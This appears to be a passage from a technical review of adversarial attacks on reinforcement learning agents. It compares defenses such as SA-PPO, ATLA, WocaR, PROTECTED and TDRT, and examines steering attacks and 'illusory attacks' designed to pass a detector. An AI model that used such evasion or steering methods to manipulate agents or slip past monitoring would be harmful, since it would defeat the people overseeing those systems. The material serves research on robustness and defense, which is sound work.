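$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*(s)}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

Once the preferred action leads by the small margin $c$ throughout $B(s)$, increasing its lead doesn't reduce the penalty further.

The method worked well against the attacks then available. PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most one gray level reduced an undefended DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, while SA-DQN still scored 21. On the simulated Humanoid, an undefended PPO agent had a return of 884 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 6,074 for the best SA-PPO agent.

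### Training with an attacker that also learns

Smoothing a policy doesn't change where it takes the agent. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both are safe without an attack, but near the bomb, even the small change of action that an attack can still cause after smoothing can be disastrous. The agent can avoid this danger only by learning to take the other route, which it has no incentive to do unless its training includes the attack.

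Early adversarial training worked badly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on half its training steps, its clean return on Hopper was 174, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, it was −11. In a comparison they published the following year, a similar method kept a clean return of 2,755 on Hopper, but the strongest attack reduced it to 291. Learning therefore did not have to collapse, but training against a weak attack still gave little protection.

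The 2021 paper proposes ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, which repeats two steps:

1. The agent trains while the adversary's network stays fixed and perturbs its observations.
2. The adversary trains by the SA-RL method while the agent's network stays fixed.

Because memory can help an agent resist a fixed adversary, the researchers also tested agents with an LSTM, a type of network that remembers past observations. On Ant, the lowest average return under any of six attacks was 33 for ATLA without memory, 716 with memory, and 3,765 with memory and a smoothing penalty. SA-PPO, which uses smoothing alone, scored 2,511, so most of the robustness on Ant seems to have come from smoothing. Memory without adversarial training didn't help on Ant; the return under attack was −513. On Walker2d, smoothing added only 20 points to the 3,219 that ATLA achieved with memory.

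The paper's text claims that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but its results show that ATLA earns lower returns under attack (976 against 1,076 on Hopper and 2,213 against 2,908 on Walker2d). The evidence supports combining all three techniques more than it supports alternating training alone.

Even the combined version remained vulnerable to a stronger attack, PA-AD, which reduced its average return on Ant to 220 in tests by Liang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues had by then developed PA-ATLA, which uses PA-AD as the adversary during training, and an agent trained this way averaged 2,986 under the same attack. An agent's measured robustness therefore depends heavily on which attacks researchers had available when they tested it.

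### Estimating the worst case directly

WocaR, the method of Liang and colleagues, doesn't train an attacker. Instead, it estimates how little the agent could earn under attack. For each state, it first works out $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$, the set of actions that some false observation in $B(s)$ could produce. This is the same kind of list that Gross and colleagues used in model checking. A second value network then learns from

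$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The equation assumes that the attacker will choose the most damaging available action at every later step. In the corridor example, cell 3 has a worst-case value of zero, since an attacker who can shift the observed position by one cell can keep the agent there.

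Liang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this equation converges to the true worst-case value. For large networks they can't compute $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ exactly, so they use convex relaxation to find a larger set that is sure to contain it. An exact solution with this larger set could underestimate the agent's worst-case value but never overestimate it. But the trained network has errors, so its estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound.

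WocaR uses the estimate to favor actions that earn a high return both with and without an attack. It also smooths the policy, giving more weight to states where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values. Lin and colleagues used a similar measure to decide when an attack would do the most damage.

Because WocaR reuses the agent's own experience, it needs less training than ATLA. On Hopper it took 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, compared with 5 million steps and 5.2 hours for PA-ATLA. On Ant it took 7.5 million steps instead of 10 million. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker, while the WocaR agent learned to lower its body.

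### Return with and without an attack

The table uses results from Liang and colleagues to compare the defenses on the same tasks and budgets. In each cell, the first number is the clean return and the second is the lowest average return under any of five attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD. The ATLA agents have both memory and smoothing. RADIAL, like SA-PPO, is a smoothing method that uses calculated limits on the network's output.

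| Training method | HalfCheetah ($\epsilon=0.15$) | Hopper ($\epsilon=0.075$) | Walker2d ($\epsilon=0.05$) | Ant ($\epsilon=0.15$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| ATLA | 6,157 / 2,576 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 5,359 / 220 |
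| PA-ATLA | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

Every defense raised the return under attack on every task, and WocaR raised it most. But its lead over PA-ATLA on Ant is small, and WocaR's designers ran the comparison. Each cell in the table gives the result for one agent of medium performance, selected from 30 training runs and tested for 50 episodes.

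Robust training reduced clean return most clearly on HalfCheetah, where the loss ranged from 12 percent for PA-ATLA to 49 percent for SA-PPO. On Ant, SA-PPO lost 25 percent, but WocaR lost less than 2 percent, well within the variation between episodes. On Hopper, all five defended agents had higher clean returns than the undefended one.

### Why robustness can cost return

The corridor shows how robust training can hurt performance. The agent has to reverse direction in cell 4 to collect its reward there, but a policy that is allowed to change only slightly from one cell to the next can't reverse sharply.

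Suppose the agent still moves toward cell 4 from every other cell, but in cell 4 it steps left or right with probability $p$ each and otherwise stays. The total variation distance between its behavior in cells 3 and 4 is then $1-p$, so a larger $p$ makes the policy smoother. Without an attack, the agent spends a share $1/(1+2p)$ of its time in cell 4 in the long run, because it sometimes steps out and then has to return.

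Now an attacker can shift the observed position by one cell. When the agent is in cell 4, the attacker shows it cell 3 or 5, and it leaves. When the agent is in a neighboring cell, the attacker shows it cell 4, so it moves back with probability only $p$ at each step. The agent's share of time in cell 4 falls to $p/(1+2p)$.

| Chance of stepping each way in cell 4 ($p$) | Distance between behavior in cells 3 and 4 | Time in cell 4 without an attack | Time in cell 4 under attack |
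|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 83% | 8% |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |

The agent gains protection only by sometimes leaving the cell where it earns reward. The attack exploits the agent's reliance on real information in the observation, and an agent that relies less on this information also performs worse when the observation is accurate.

If the reward were in cell 7, at the end of the corridor, the agent could move right in every cell and let the wall stop it. This policy would earn the full reward, and a false position could not change the agent's action. A robust agent therefore has to give up reward only when $B(s)$ contains observations that require different actions in different true states.

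A budget of one gray level per pixel is too small to make one Pong screen look like another, and SA-DQN's clean score did not fall in that game. In Freeway, its clean score was 30, compared with 34 for an undefended agent. But RADIAL scored 33.1 in Freeway both without an attack and under PGD with the same budget, so most of SA-DQN's loss probably came from its training method rather than from a conflict between robustness and clean score in the game itself. Convex relaxation can overestimate how much the output might change, and a penalty based on an overestimate may smooth the network more than necessary.

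### When robust agents score higher

Smoothing can also help an agent learn. On Humanoid, whose observations contain 376 numbers, Zhang and colleagues used it to raise the clean return from 5,271 to 6,624. The starting figure is imprecise, since the same undefended agent averaged 5,648 under random noise, but the improvement was consistent when they repeated the training at least 15 times. With DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, smoothing raised the clean return from 1,487 to as much as 2,254 on Ant and from 1,870 to as much as 4,540 on Walker2d.

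Ordinary training had left much room for improvement in these cases. Zhang and colleagues note that Humanoid is usually hard to train. On Ant, DDPG earned far less than PPO agents, which earn over 5,000. A penalty on needless sensitivity may make training steadier and so produce a better policy. On HalfCheetah, PPO had already learned to run fast, so smoothing had less room to improve the policy and could harm it more.

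On Hopper, robust training can either raise or lower the clean return. SA-PPO with a well-chosen penalty raised it from 3,167 to 3,705, but the strongest penalty that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2021 reduced it to 1,436. Liang and colleagues found a similar limit with WocaR on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. As they gave the worst-case estimate more weight, the return under attack rose and the clean return fell. A moderately smoothed agent can therefore outperform an undefended one both with and without an attack, but once training has removed the needless sensitivity, further robustness tends to lower the clean return.

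### Choosing among several policies

A single policy has to compromise between episodes with and without an attack. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) avoids part of this compromise by training several policies and choosing among them during use. Its method, PROTECTED, adds a policy to the set if it does better against some attacker than the policies already there. During training, the attacker looks for perturbations that give the new policy the greatest advantage over the others, not those that do the most damage.

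At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy at random. It then uses the episode's return to update the selection probabilities, which rise for policies with higher returns. If a policy had a 20 percent chance of being drawn, its return counts five times in the update, to make up for the episodes in which the agent drew another policy. This is a standard method for choosing among options with unknown and changing payoffs.

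With $N$ policies, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's average shortfall over $T$ episodes, compared with the best single policy in the set, is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{N\log N}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20 percent of the highest possible return. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the agent identified its best policy within 800 episodes.

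On HalfCheetah, PROTECTED had a clean return of 7,095, close to the undefended agent's 7,117, and its lowest average return under four attacks was 4,411. The two figures were 5,769 and 4,312 on Ant, both above WocaR's, and 6,319 and 5,803 on Walker2d. The clean return on Walker2d is 41 percent higher than the undefended PPO agent's in the results of Liang and colleagues, so some of the improvement on that task probably came from more effective training rather than switching between policies.

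The method takes about twice as long to train as PA-ATLA or WocaR. It also needs several episodes under attack to learn which policy to use, and it can't switch within an episode, so it offers less protection against an attacker who strikes only once. Liu and colleagues prove that a small set of policies isn't always enough. In one problem with two states, two actions and episodes of $H$ steps, any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies performs noticeably worse than the best possible response to some attacker. For 20-step episodes, $2^H$ is more than a million. In the four locomotion tasks, however, three policies outperformed the earlier defenses under PA-AD.

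A January 2026 proposal aims to reduce the trade-off during training instead. The agent trains against reward-preserving attacks, which are limited so that it can still earn a good return while under attack. These should be easier to learn from than attacks that make a good return impossible.

### What a certificate guarantees

All these results come from tests against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could overturn them. A *certified defense* comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can have a given effect. The bounds from convex relaxation can provide such a proof. If the preferred action's lowest possible Q-value over $B(s)$ is above every other action's highest, no perturbation in $B(s)$ can change the agent's choice.

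Zhang and colleagues calculated how often they could prove that an attacker with a budget of one gray level per pixel couldn't change an SA-DQN agent's action. They certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner. If every action in an episode is certified, an attacker with that budget can't change the episode or the agent's return, whatever the attacker's goal.

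A single uncertified action removes this guarantee, because a perturbation that changes the action may lead the game into states where nobody has checked the agent's choices. But an uncertified action isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the proof may fail only because the calculated bounds are too loose. Zhang and colleagues could certify fewer than half of the RoadRunner agent's actions, yet PGD didn't lower its score.

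For robots with continuous actions, the same calculation bounds how far each action can move, but not the effect on the return. Zhang and colleagues thought that guaranteeing a return was impossible for most tasks because the environment and its rewards are too complex. Liang and colleagues object that methods which certify each action's value separately don't account for later perturbations. They also describe work that uses *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to a network's input, to derive certificates for trained policies, but they consider this work mostly theoretical.

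A certificate applies only to the perturbation budget used to calculate it. When Liang and colleagues raised the budget from one to three gray levels, PA-AD reduced SA-DQN's score from 30 to 9.5 in Freeway and from about 44,600 to 5,500 in RoadRunner.

### Realistic images outside the budget

Another kind of defense repairs the observation before the agent acts on it. The forecasting defense of Lin, Liu and colleagues replaced a suspicious frame with a predicted one. Diffusion-based repair uses an image-generating model trained on real observations to turn a perturbed image into a similar but more realistic one, which should remove the attacker's changes.

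SHIFT, an attack presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, defeated both robustly trained agents and diffusion-based repair. Its false images look realistic but differ from the true ones by more than the budgets used in robust training. An example would be a Pong screen with the ball moved. Only a few pixels change, but each changes by far more than $\epsilon$, so the image lies outside the set that smoothing and certificates depend on. A repair model is unlikely to alter the image because it already looks like a real screen.

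Enlarging $B(s)$ to include such images would bring back the problem from the corridor, because an agent that acts the same wherever the ball appears to be can't play Pong, even though it can't be misled about the ball's position.

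## Whether robust training stops an attacker with its own goal

Most of these defenses protect the victim's return, which an attacker with its own goal may not care about. Bai and colleagues say targeted attacks often get past reward-based defenses. Yamabe and colleagues, whose imitation attack BIA made robot arms do the opposite of their tasks, tested six defenses against such attacks, including a new method called time-discounted robust training (TDRT).

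### Training against an unknown goal

Suppose $R_{\text{tgt}}$ is a reward that is highest when the victim behaves exactly as the attacker wants. Let $J(\pi)$ be the victim's expected return and $J_{\text{tgt}}(\pi)$ the expected return measured by $R_{\text{tgt}}$. Ideally, the defender would solve

$$\min_\pi\; -J(\pi)+\lambda\Big(\max_\nu J_{\text{tgt}}(\pi\circ\nu)-J_{\text{tgt}}(\pi)\Big).$$

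The bracketed term is the most an attacker can gain by falsifying observations, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the defender gives it. If the attacker only wants to lower the victim's return, $R_{\text{tgt}}$ is $-R$ and the defender can train against it. If the attacker has any other goal, the defender doesn't know $R_{\text{tgt}}$.

Adversarial training methods such as ATLA use an adversary that only tries to reduce the victim's return, which in effect assumes $R_{\text{tgt}}=-R$. An attack that raises the return, as BIA did when it made slow robots run faster, counts as harmless under this assumption. PROTECTED favors whichever policy has earned the most, so it might even come to favor the policy that the attacker exploits best.

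When the attacker's task is the opposite of the victim's, an attack that achieves it also lowers the victim's return. A robot arm trained to open a window can't earn a high return by closing it, so an attacker could not make the arm close the window if the arm kept a high return under every attack. If such an attack succeeds against an adversarially trained arm, either the adversary used in training must have missed some damaging attacks or the training budget was too small.

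### Perturbations that training did not anticipate

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested SA-DQN and RADIAL agents on changes an attacker can make without knowing anything about the agent, such as slightly rotating, shifting or brightening the screen. In BankHeist and Pong, rotating the screen by 1.4 to 3 degrees or shifting it by one or two pixels cut every agent's score by at least 98 percent, whether or not it had robust training. When Korkmaz varied the size of the changes, the robust agents often did worse than ordinary ones. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to each pixel's brightness made a robustly trained agent's score collapse but hardly affected an ordinary agent's. Robust agents did better in some cases. For example, blurring the screen in BankHeist reduced an ordinary agent's score by 98 percent and SA-DQN's by less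 than 1 percent.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), an earlier paper by Korkmaz, reports that adversarially trained policies have a different pattern of sensitivity from ordinary ones. Robust training may therefore move some weaknesses to other parts of the input instead of removing them.

Yamabe and colleagues cite Korkmaz's work for their claim that adversarial training is effective only against the reward-lowering attack it was designed to counter. The work supports this claim only indirectly, because Korkmaz changed the kind of perturbation rather than the attacker's goal and measured how much score the agent lost. SA-DQN and RADIAL are also smoothing methods, so the results are as much evidence against smoothing, which TDRT relies on, as against training with an adversary.

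### A bound for any target

To avoid having to know $R_{\text{tgt}}$, Yamabe and colleagues limit the attacker's gain by how much false observations can change the victim's actions. Let $G_\pi=(1-\gamma)J_{\text{tgt}}(\pi)$ be the attacker's average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and let $\bar R$ be the largest size of that reward. Their theorem is

$$\left(\frac{G_{\pi\circ\nu}-G_\pi}{\sqrt2\,\bar R}\right)^2\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,(\pi\circ\nu)(\cdot|s)\big)\Big],$$

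where $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states that the victim reaches at step $t$ without an attack. (The paper states the theorem for the discounted sum $J_{\text{tgt}}$, but its proof uses the average, and the inequality can fail for the sum.)

The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker's average reward depends only on how often each state and action occur together. An attack that changes these frequencies by a total variation distance $D$ can raise the average by at most $2\bar R D$.
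2. This distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so a limit on the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies also limits the gain.
3. That divergence can arise only from changes in the victim's actions. A change at step $t$ can affect everything from that step on, which makes up a share $\gamma^t$ of the discounted total.

Early actions count more because the attacker's reward is discounted. With $\gamma=0.99$, a change at step 0 can affect all of that reward, a change at step 100 can affect 37 percent of it, and a change at step 500 can affect less than 1 percent.

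Like the earlier bound on lost return, this one is too loose to certify a trained agent. Suppose a false observation can shift a single motor command by $d$ standard deviations at every step. The bound guarantees that the attacker gains no more than a tenth of $\bar R$ per step only if $d$ is below 0.001. A more careful version of the proof removes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, but $d$ would still have to be below 0.01.

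Zhang and colleagues' bound holds for any reward function, so a defender can apply it to $-R_{\text{tgt}}$ to bound the attacker's gain for any target. This contradicts Yamabe and colleagues' claim that earlier guarantees for smoothing cover only reward-lowering attacks. Their new theorem adds more weight on early steps and an average over the states the victim normally visits, whereas the older bound used the worst state anywhere.

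### From the bound to TDRT

TDRT drops the unknown reward and penalizes the sum from the theorem instead:

$$\min_\pi\; -J(\pi)+\lambda\,\max_\nu\sum_{s_t}\gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\big\|\,(\pi\circ\nu)(\cdot|s_t)\big).$$

The sum runs over a batch of states from the victim's own experience, each stored with the step at which it occurred. The program limits the divergence by convex relaxation, as SA-PPO does, and adjusts the network so that its output on the false observation moves toward its output on the true one. The defender has to choose the size of $B(s)$ without knowing the attacker's real budget. (The published pseudocode adds the penalty where it should subtract it, presumably a misprint.)

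Apart from the factor $\gamma^t$, this is the same as SA-PPO. Yamabe and colleagues argue that uniform smoothing restricts the policy more than necessary late in an episode, and that relaxing it then should preserve return when there is no attack. Training a victim agent on the window-opening task took 4.5 hours with TDRT, 3.8 with SA-PPO and 7.8 with ATLA.

### Seven agents under six attacks

Yamabe and colleagues trained an undefended PPO agent and six defended ones on each of ten Meta-World tasks. RAD, a defense the other comparisons did not include, minimizes regret, the difference between the victim's reward with and without an attack. RAD's code isn't public, so the researchers wrote their own version.

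They attacked every agent with SA-RL, PA-AD, targeted PGD, random noise and both versions of BIA, using a budget of 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows the attacker's average reward from the most successful of the six attacks, so lower numbers mean a safer victim. Each row names the attacker's task, not the victim's. In the first row, for example, the victims had learned to open the window.

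| Attacker's task | PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,378 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Open window | 566 | 586 | 671 | 501 | 295 | 272 | 254 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open drawer | 1,607 | 1,158 | 954 | 736 | 579 | 403 | 378 |
| Close faucet | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
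| Open faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,832 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 4,067 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 534 | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 30 |
| Lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 992 | 712 | 562 | 482 | 487 |
| Unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 712 |

These are the highest values in the paper's full results. Its summary table sometimes gives a lower one, such as 4,270 for ATLA on closing the window. The difference matters most for pressing the handle, where the summary gives 1,928 for TDRT but the full results show SA-RL earning 4,067 against it. Unless 4,067 is a misprint, TDRT failed on two tasks rather than one.

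Adversarial training with ATLA gave unreliable protection. It cut the attacker's reward for pulling the handle from 4,268 to 534 and halved it for locking the door. But it was nearly ineffective for closing the window, and on four of the ten tasks the attacker earned more against ATLA than against the undefended agent. In their conference slides, Yamabe and colleagues call adversarial training "ineffective here", which overstates its failure.

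Smoothing was a better defense. The best attack's average reward over the ten tasks was 3,234 against PPO, 2,860 against ATLA, 1,687 against WocaR, 1,500 against TDRT and 765 against SA-PPO. The remaining reward often reflects partial credit more than control over the agent. For example, on the window-closing task, random noise alone earned 422 against TDRT, and the best attack earned only 60 more.

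Some of the low attack scores may overstate the victims' safety. When BIA was used to make the SA-PPO agent close the window, it scored 21, while random noise scored 478. An attack that does worse than noise has failed to learn, so a better-trained attacker might score higher. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that BIA's training may collapse against very robust victims and that TDRT provides no certified guarantee of robustness.

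### The drawer that TDRT could not keep open

TDRT fails most clearly on closing the drawer, where the best attack earned 4,860 against it and only 4 against SA-PPO. SA-PPO's robustness came with a much lower return without an attack. It earned 2,156 for opening the drawer, compared with 4,714 for the undefended agent and 4,237 for TDRT.

Changing the strength of the penalty did not produce an agent that was both safe and competent. With $\lambda=0.1$, SA-PPO had a clean return of 4,129, but the best attack earned 4,809. With $\lambda=0.2$, the best attack earned only 5, but the clean return fell to 2,183. TDRT kept its clean return above 4,100 at all five values of $\lambda$ tested, but the best attack always earned at least 4,592.

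Closing a drawer is an easy target, since even random noise sometimes made an undefended victim do it. SA-PPO may have resisted the attack only because it had become too insensitive to do much with the drawer. Its reward for closing the drawer was close to zero even under random noise, which fits this explanation, but the averages don't show what the arm did.

### How much clean return does time discounting save?

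The next table gives clean returns on the *victim's* own task. The paper labels these rows, too, by the attacker's task, so its "drawer-close" row describes an agent that opens drawers.

| Victim's own task | PPO | SA-PPO | TDRT | TDRT's gain over SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 4,508 | 4,367 | 4,412 | 1.0% |
| Close window | 4,543 | 4,092 | 4,383 | 7.1% |
| Open drawer | 4,714 | 2,156 | 4,237 | 96.5% |
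| Close drawer | 4,868 | 4,161 | 4,802 | 15.4% |
| Open faucet | 4,544 | 4,304 | 4,740 | 10.1% |
| Close faucet | 4,754 | 4,380 | 4,630 | 5.7% |
| Pull handle | 4,442 | 3,226 | 4,321 | 33.9% |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 4,094 | 4,468 | 9.1% |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 2,299 | 2,769 | 20.4% |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 2,017 | 3,680 | 82.5% |

TDRT had the higher return on every task, and Yamabe and colleagues report an average gain of 28.2 percent with comparable robustness. Two tasks, opening the drawer and locking the door, account for almost two-thirds of that average, and the median gain is about 13 percent. The drawer task shouldn't count as a gain at comparable robustness, because TDRT did not stop the attack there. Without that task, the average gain is 21 percent.

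Comparing the two methods at the same $\lambda$ also favors TDRT's clean return, because $\gamma^t$ is never more than 1 and TDRT therefore applies less smoothing overall. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a 500-step episode, $\gamma^t$ would average about 0.2. Some of the gain could therefore come from weaker smoothing rather than from its timing.

Tests with different values of $\lambda$ help to separate the two effects. For the window-closing victim, SA-PPO with $\lambda=0.1$ held the best attack to 253 and had a clean return of 4,219. TDRT with $\lambda=0.3$ held it to 254 and had a clean return of 4,383, which is 4 percent higher. In similar comparisons, TDRT's clean return was about 1 percent higher for the window-opening victim and 15 percent higher for the drawer-closing one, although SA-PPO's return on the drawer-closing task varied widely between episodes. Time discounting seems to help, but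 usually by less than the headline figure. The tables don't show how much the results would vary between training runs of the same agent.

In simulated locomotion without an attack, TDRT's return was 8 percent higher than SA-PPO's on Ant, 21 percent higher on HalfCheetah and less than 1 percent higher on Hopper. Under attacks meant to lower reward, the two methods had similar returns. In MiniGrid, they performed about equally.

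### Attacks that raise the victim's return

Yamabe and colleagues also tested TDRT on the deliberately slow robots that an attacker tries to speed up. The strongest attack raised the undefended Ant's return by 1,654 and the TDRT-trained Ant's by 481. TDRT reduced the increase in return by about two-thirds on HalfCheetah and by half on Hopper.

TDRT also helped an agent that navigated by images. In the 8-by-8 maze, PA-AD had brought an undefended agent's reward close to the target policy's, but it raised the reward of an agent trained with TDRT only from 0.43 to 0.58.

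A defense based on return should be least useful in these cases, but the researchers didn't include ATLA, WocaR or SA-PPO in these tests. The results therefore show that smoothing can limit such attacks, but they don't establish whether adversarial training can.

### An attacker who waits

The weights $\gamma^t$ are based on the assumption that the attacker discounts its own reward, but an attacker that cares only where the victim ends up has no reason to do so. Yamabe and colleagues exclude enchanting attacks from their scope and don't discuss this problem, but it follows from their formula.

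Suppose the attacker earns $\bar R$ for each step the victim spends in a chosen state from step 500 onward, and nothing before then. With $\gamma=0.99$, an attacker that always succeeds raises $G$ by less than 1 percent of $\bar R$. It could therefore succeed every time without violating even a guarantee that its gain stays below 1 percent of $\bar R$.

The same kind of proof gives a more useful bound for such an attacker. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the victim is in the chosen state at step $T$ without an attack, and $p_T^\nu$ the probability under attack. Then

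$$p_T^\nu-p_T\le\sqrt{\frac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,(\pi\circ\nu)(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]}.$$

Every step before $T$ now has the same weight, as in SA-PPO's penalty. When the attacker has a target state, the theory therefore supports uniform smoothing rather than time discounting.

How much this matters depends on the task. TDRT's policy doesn't receive the time step as an input, so if the victim meets similar states early and late, the early smoothing protects both. States that occur only late are more vulnerable, such as when an arm is about to release an object it has carried across the table. At step 400, the penalty has less than 2 percent of its initial weight, so an attacker could wait until then and falsify only the last few observations.

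The Meta-World tests don't show whether robust training stops an attacker with its own goal, because the attacker could falsify observations throughout the episode and earned reward at every step. A more direct test would allow attacks only near the end of the episode, measure only the final state, and compare SA-PPO and TDRT agents that earn equal returns when not attacked.

TDRT was published at ICLR 2026, and there seems to be no independent replication or published reply yet. Newer attack papers don't necessarily test attackers with their own goals. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* includes victims trained with an adversary and victims smoothed by the SA-MDP method, but it measures the attack's success by how far their performance falls.

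## What steering shows about an agent's goals

A steered agent's weights don't change, but its actions now serve the attacker. One interpretation is that the agent still pursues its own goal but acts on false beliefs, like a driver who follows a falsified map to the wrong town. Another is that the agent never had a goal, only a mapping from inputs to actions that earned reward in training, and that the attack exposes this. The two interpretations often predict the same actions, so a successful attack alone can't show which is right.

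In the corridor example, the agent has learned to walk to cell 4, and the attacker leads it to cell 7 by showing it cell 3 while it stands in cell 6. An agent trying to reach cell 4 would move right on seeing cell 3, but so would an agent that only looks up its move for each cell in a table. Steering doesn't require a victim with a goal, since Hussenot and colleagues made a network with random weights follow their target policy. But people also follow false signs, so being easy to steer doesn't prove that an agent has no goal.

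In a sense every agent, including a person, maps inputs to actions, so the mapping reading must also claim that no goal predicts the agent's behavior in new situations better than a list of its trained responses. One way to test this is to change what the goal requires without attacking the agent. If the prize visibly moves to cell 2, an agent that pursues the prize will go there, while one that follows a fixed table will still walk to cell 4. When Yin and colleagues moved the goal of their block-pushing robot without attacking it, the robot hardly changed its movements, which fits the mapping reading. But its demonstrations showed only one goal, and an agent trained with many goals might do better.

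### Is the truth still in the image?

If an attacker redraws a Pong screen with the ball somewhere else, the image no longer shows the ball's true position. Even a perfect player would move the paddle to the wrong place, much as a traveler with a falsified map would take the wrong road. But changing each pixel by 0.001 leaves the ball visibly where it was, so an agent that errs on this image has all the information it needs to choose correctly.

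CopyCAT's masks are especially hard to explain as false beliefs. The same "left" mask makes the victim go left on almost any screen, although left is the best move on only some of them. To work through false beliefs, the mask would have to create a different one on each screen that made left the best move. The mask probably acts fairly directly on the network's scores for each action instead.

A defender of the false-belief reading can reply that the network misperceived the image and then pursued its goal based on that misperception. Testing this requires some access to the network's internal representations. The attack by Rathbun and colleagues on world models makes the victim plan as though it were in another state. This creates a false belief in a fairly literal sense, even though the image barely changes.

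For a network without a separate world model, researchers can train a probe, a small second network that reads the state of the environment from the first network's internal activity. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses a probe on models that generate chess moves. One of its attackers plays the legal move that most increases the error in the probe's reading of the board. Another plays the move that makes an illegal reply most likely. Comparing the two attacks helps show whether errors about the board cause errors in play.

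The same probing method could test a steered agent. If the probe decodes the false state that would justify the agent's action, that supports the false-belief reading. If it still decodes the true state while the agent acts wrongly, the attack has probably bypassed any such belief. Neither result would be conclusive, because a probe can find information the network never uses.

### When observations contradict past actions

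An agent with memory could check for tampering by testing whether each new observation is likely given the previous one and its own action. Similarly, a driver who turns left and sees the road bend as if the car had turned right has reason to distrust the view. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks designed to pass this check.

Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over the sequences of observations and actions that the victim normally experiences, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under an attack $\nu$. An illusory attack lowers the victim's return as far as possible while keeping

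$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\eta,$$

where $\eta$ limits how detectable the attack is. If $\eta=0$, the victim's experience has exactly its usual distribution, and no test on that experience can do better than guessing.

In their example, a one-step game starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time, and the best action depends on the state. An attacker who always shows the victim the wrong state lowers its expected return from 1 to 0. But the victim then sees A two-thirds of the time, so it can detect the attack over repeated games. A perfect illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The victim then sees A with probability $\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13$, the same as without an attack. Its expected return falls only to 1/6, so the attacker does less damage in exchange for avoiding detection.

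In a longer task, the attacker can choose a false starting state and simulate how the environment would respond from there to each of the victim's real actions. The victim then sees a consistent but false world. This is possible only if the attacker knows how the environment works and the victim has no access to its true rewards.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks, using a detector trained on normal episodes and tuned to a 3 percent false-alarm rate. The detector caught standard observation attacks almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of the two simplest tasks also spotted the standard attacks easily, but they flagged illusory attacks about as often as unattacked episodes. So small a study could have missed a moderate difference.

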